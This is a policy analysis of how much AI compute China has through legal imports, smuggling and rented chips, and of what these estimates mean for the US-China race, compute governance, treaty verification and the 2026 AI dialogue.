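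Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch then raises the total to include chips sold outside this group, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an upper limit of 2.3 million.

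Epoch then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval because a very high draw from one estimate is usually averaged with a less extreme draw from the other. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share some evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider. For example, a Financial Times investigation used in the resale estimate may describe some of the same Supermicro servers as the diversion estimate.

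The detection rate matters most on the diversion side. If investigators have detected 200,000 smuggled chips, the total is 200,000 divided by the share of smuggling they detect:

| Detection rate | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 250,000 |
| 25% | 800,000 |
| 10% | 2 million |

Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%, which it bases partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips, and one big case can change an estimate considerably. When the Supermicro charges became public, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

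Epoch estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled and ChinaTalk estimates 378,000, but their estimates of the chips' total computing power differ more. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

Directly documented cases involve much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million. These records confirm that smuggling happens, but not whether the total is closer to 300,000 or a million chips.

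Trade statistics offer a check on the larger figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a September 2026 analysis found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of dollars to compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 180,000 H100e. However, trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as one country recording a shipment by its origin and the other by its first destination. Some of the servers may also belong to cases already in Epoch's database, so adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 could count them twice.

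### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had located only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch therefore assumes in its model that between 0 and 50,000 of the chips went to China.

More allegations followed in November 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* cites The Information's claim that she helped move 240,000 restricted chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. If true, this one network moved almost as much compute as the low end of Epoch's range for all smuggling.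 No court has established the claim. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that the Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024.

Some of Megaspeed's business was renting out computing capacity, which US law generally allowed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that internal records list $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025, including agreements to supply computing capacity to an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore through 2028. The sum includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. A chip counts as remote access if Alibaba uses it in Malaysia and as smuggled if it is in Shanghai, and an estimate has to avoid counting it as both.

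Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, gave a closed interview in the House on 1 December. Afterwards, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The committee's Republicans said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports both statements. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

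The testimony confirmed that smuggling happens, which every estimate already assumed, but it gave no new figure for how many chips were diverted. McGuire considers that figure the most important thing the hearings should have established. Nvidia's own sales records might not show it either. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but McGuire notes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

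### Rented chips

Before the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they couldn't buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, equal to roughly 34,000 H100s. Other Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a very uncertain estimate of between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, then subtracts chips owned by China or by companies without a cloud business, and capacity that US AI labs use. It assumes that Chinese companies rent everything left over. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. Press reports must miss some deals, which is a reason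 to prefer ChinaTalk's figure of about a million. But some of the reported clusters may not have been finished, which would make the lower limit too high.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but these examples suggest they can. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than the delay.

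### Why China's share is 5%, 8% or 14%

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure covers legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, and Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the same 20 million H100e. The other chips it counts explain most of the difference:

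| Chips counted | Share of world compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 5% | 5% |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch's median) | 3% | 8% |
| Chips from smaller Chinese designers | 1% | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk's estimate) | 5% | 14% |

The 5% share is useful for comparing what companies officially own, 8% or 9% is closer to what is physically in China, and 14% is closer to what Chinese developers can use. An Epoch analysis of customs records from October 2026 supports the 8% or 9% figure. It found that about 10% of the AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States.

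The world total already includes smuggled and rented chips under other owners. Crediting China with the chips it rents from Oracle therefore requires subtracting them from Oracle's share to avoid counting them twice.

### What H100e leaves out

H100e doesn't count memory speed, so it understates the H20's capability. An H20 moves about 4 terabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 3.35 for an H100. By that measure, China's 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s, rather than the 224,000 they count for in H100e. Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models, so China's capacity to serve users may be considerably larger than its H100e total suggests.

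The error for Huawei's chips probably goes the other way. Their rated speed is a poor guide to how well developers can use them with weaker software, and Blablová and Rahman found that China's top AI developers still relied mainly on Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that a single total is only a partial measure, in reply to Huang, who has asked why China couldn't simply use four or ten times as many chips. Training a large model takes many good chips working together, and Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

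A count of chips sold also includes broken and idle ones. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burnt out, and Nvidia doesn't service large clusters of smuggled chips. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus Explained*, idle capacity was a particular problem in early 2025, when many Chinese companies had stopped training new models and demand for running existing ones hadn't caught up.

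According to another reader of Zakaria's article, a government speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. This official total is hard to compare with the estimates above without knowing which operations it counts. It equals about 800,000 H100e if it counts 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it counts 16-bit ones, as is more common in China. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China. Adding up known data centres wouldn't establish the true total, because Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such data for China as a lower bound.

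### China's share in 2026

These shares describe the end of 2025 and go out of date quickly. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch forecasts that Nvidia will add 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei will add 880,000. As a rough estimate, this would raise the world total from 20 million to about 44 million. The compute inside China would rise from 1.8 million to 2.7 million, but its share of the total would fall from 9% to about 6%. If Beijing also let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, China's share would be about 7.5%. New chips from Google and Amazon would lower these percentages, while further smuggling and chips from smaller Chinese designers would raise them.

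Demand is probably growing faster than that. Corvino considers cases in which China's inference demand doubles, grows fivefold or tenfold during 2026. China would then need about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e if it kept using only 20% of its chips at a time. It could instead use more of its existing chips at a time. By Corvino's method, 2.8 million H100e could handle a doubling if the share in use rose to about 35%, but fivefold growth would require more than 80%.

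Chinese companies already seem short of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes shortages holding back Chinese AI, and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Renting chips abroad would be the quickest way to get more compute, but the November 2026 rule now restricts it.

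## What the estimates imply for the race, compute governance and cooperation

On the central estimates, the United States has several times as much AI compute as China. Supporters of the export controls argue that keeping this lead makes the world safer. The full argument has three premises: compute largely determines how capable a country's AI is, the gap will last for years, and the leading country will use some of its lead to be careful.

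McGuire argues mainly from national security, and that argument depends only on the first two premises. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, added the third in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls.

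### Testing the three premises

Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip numbers. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and are some months behind the leading US models. In its customs analysis, Epoch found about seven times as much AI compute in the United States as in China. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a sevenfold disadvantage would put China about 21 months behind. The actual lag seems to be shorter, perhaps because Chinese companies rent chips abroad, concentrate their compute on a few models and learn from American research. However, comparisons of public models leave out any stronger ones that US companies have not released.

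The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving methods after October 2022. Around major US policy announcements, developers also made more copies of open-source language-model projects to work on, with an increase of 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and 0.012 for those linked to the United States. These findings are correlations, and copying a project shows interest in open models rather than progress in capability.

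Jin and colleagues also cite DeepSeek, which trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800. But the H800 calculated as fast as the H100, so DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that developers can do without advanced chips. American companies can also copy efficient methods and run them on more hardware. Amodei argued similarly in January 2025 that companies usually spend the savings from efficiency on training a better model.

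The second premise looks sound for the next few years, since Epoch expects Huawei's output with Chinese memory to be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. The analyst Chen Jing, a Chinese critic of the controls, concedes in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) that they may delay China's access to some high-end chips, but says they "cannot stop the diffusion of technological knowledge" and that "Washington is going to great lengths merely to buy itself some time". Amodei also wants to buy time, so he and Chen disagree mainly about what that time is worth.

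The third premise has less support. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents in September, but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Both men treat the lead as something to keep rather than use up. ThePrint reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have called for "pacing the frontier", which suggests they don't think the companies are slowing down enough on their own.

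A US lead could still make regulation easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that strong chip controls and strong security could keep frontier AI development inside the United States. If the federal government chose to regulate that development, it could then do so without fearing that it would happen elsewhere, at least in the short term.

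### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how a lead affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. Cutting safety therefore helps a team win, but the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

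A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

1. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ.
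2. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
4. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. A wider lead makes it safer, but more enmity makes it less safe. In this invented example, export controls widen the lead by a third:

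| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Safety (Δ / e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Wider lead, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Wider lead, much more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

The controls reduce the risk only if enmity rises by less than a third, to below about 0.67. The calculation uses the second team's enmity, so the result depends on how much China would mind an American win.

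The second team might be another US company. If it is 0.2 behind the leader and has an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level can be only 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, however far behind China is. If the closest race is between US companies, controls on China don't slow it.

The model also assumes the third premise, because the leader always chooses as much safety as it can without losing. A real company might prefer to release products sooner. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: every team has the same enmity, no team is uncertain about the safety levels, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. Nobody can measure enmity between the United States and China on the model's scale. We can use the model to see which changes raise or lower the risk, but not to estimate how large the real risk is.

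### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can increase the risk. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity and μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
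|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing chooses a moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private or public information, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

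Estimates of Chinese compute are information of this kind, but whether they make the race more dangerous depends on how close they show it to be. The table averages over close and uneven races. In its first row, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.75, while a leader that knows it is ahead by more than 0.75 would choose a higher one. Good evidence of a wide US lead could therefore reduce the risk, and evidence that China was catching up could increase it. Exaggerating China's compute would also be dangerous, because US companies might cut safety in response to a rival that wasn't close.

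### Counting and denying chips

Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, limiting or verifying the use of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons to focus on compute: large training runs need visible infrastructure, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and computing operations can be counted. Smuggling, remote access and a separate Chinese supply chain each weaken this approach in a different way.

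Smuggling makes it hard to keep chips out of China and to count the ones it has. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company accused of diverting chips to China, shows how easily a buyer can pass the checks. McGuire cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore entity. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. One of its main suppliers was Aivres, the US affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres can buy chips without a licence because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

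Rented chips are easier to govern than smuggled ones, even though their users can be in another country, because the cloud company knows where the chips are, keeps billing records and can cut off a customer. Ansari thinks these records can already be used for monitoring, although customers can split their work between providers. If the November 2026 rule pushes Chinese companies from rented chips to smuggled or domestic ones, Washington will have less information about what they do.

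China's own supply chain is the most serious problem in the long run. The United States can't deny China chips that Huawei and SMIC make, or require those chips to report their location. The controls still have some effect because Chinese output is low and most of the world's AI chips depend on a few companies in the United States and its partner countries. Monitoring would need China's agreement, but Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make it easier by concentrating compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree.

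Low chip output limits China's total AI capacity much more than it limits any single project. Epoch estimates that even with only Chinese memory, Huawei could make enough chips in 2026 for one cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Export controls alone therefore can't guarantee that China won't carry out a single large training run.

### What a treaty would have to verify

If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, the limit they chose would affect how many chips a violator needed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for four months at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations. That is 40 times the 10^25 threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. About 2,400 H100s could reach the EU threshold in the same time.

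Epoch's 90% interval for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The difference, 1.31 million, would be enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 H100s, and even the low end would be enough for nearly three. Inspectors should be able to produce a much narrower estimate, because they would start from declared inventories and sales records rather than press reports. But they would have to cut the uncertainty about undeclared chips more than tenfold to rule out even one such cluster.

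They couldn't look only for huge buildings, either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could train a large model together, and 100,000 chips would make 20 such groups. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They and Ansari describe several ways to do this:

| Proposal | How it would work | Readiness and main difficulty |
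|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Inspectors count declared chips and check that they stay in place | Possible now, if governments allow access |
| Location checks | A chip's response times to servers around the world show roughly where it is | Needs new chips or an added processor; a stolen security key would allow false locations |
| Bandwidth limits | A group of, say, 128 chips can run models but is poorly connected to other groups, so it can't train efficiently with them | Needs small hardware changes and physical access |
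| Secure add-on processors | A tamper-resistant processor checks what the AI chip is doing | Scher and Thiergart thought one version could take under two years to design and test |
| On-chip metering | The chip counts its own operations | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread |

The Chip Security Act would be a step towards tracking chips. Software that detects AI training from signs such as power use has reached 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperate, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to hide their training.

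Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. If companies started developing on-chip metering now, it would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. By then China may have a much larger chip industry, and a treaty would need Chinese factories to install the same mechanisms. Ansari argues that the hardware should reveal tampering rather than prevent it completely, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This standard is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors can return to check the hardware.

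### Do controls help or hurt cooperation?

Verification would need China's consent. In principle, the controls could help obtain it, because Washington could offer chips in exchange for inspections or limits on training. This would work only if China wanted the chips and the United States were willing to sell them.

Both conditions look doubtful for now. Beijing has held back large-scale imports of the H200, and Bessent speaks of a "paucity of orders" from China. Blackwell chips or lithography machines would probably be worth more to Beijing, but Congress is considering bills that would stop the president from offering them. When Washington sells licences for a share of the revenue, it gets no safety commitments in return.

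The opposite view is that the controls destroy the trust that cooperation needs. On 13 November, when asked about the proposed restrictions, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed the "abuse of export control measures", according to Global Times. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that further curbs will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If Chinese leaders believe that, they may see American pressure as a reason to wait for a better deal.

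Yet Chinese officials and scholars haven't publicly made ending the controls a condition for talks. "We should not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation," Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which warns that rival powers could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Countries that don't trust each other can still share an interest in avoiding that, but letting inspectors into data centres would take much more trust.

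### The AI dialogue of 2026

The US and China held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The next official dialogue came more than two years later. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start one, and officials held the first session that September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

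During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a communication channel for AI incidents. They announced nearly identical terms, though Washington called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Bessent later said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

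Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. A Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one announces rules for the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods.

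There is no public sign that the two leaders negotiated over chip controls in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Washington had curtailed remote access. The remote access rule took effect on the day of the meeting, but the leaders still met and discussed AI risks. This counts against the claim that controls make all cooperation impossible, although the leaders agreed on little that required them to trust each other.

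According to Brookings, the two sides still have to settle how the dialogue relates to chip controls, among other issues. Trump and Xi could discuss this when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
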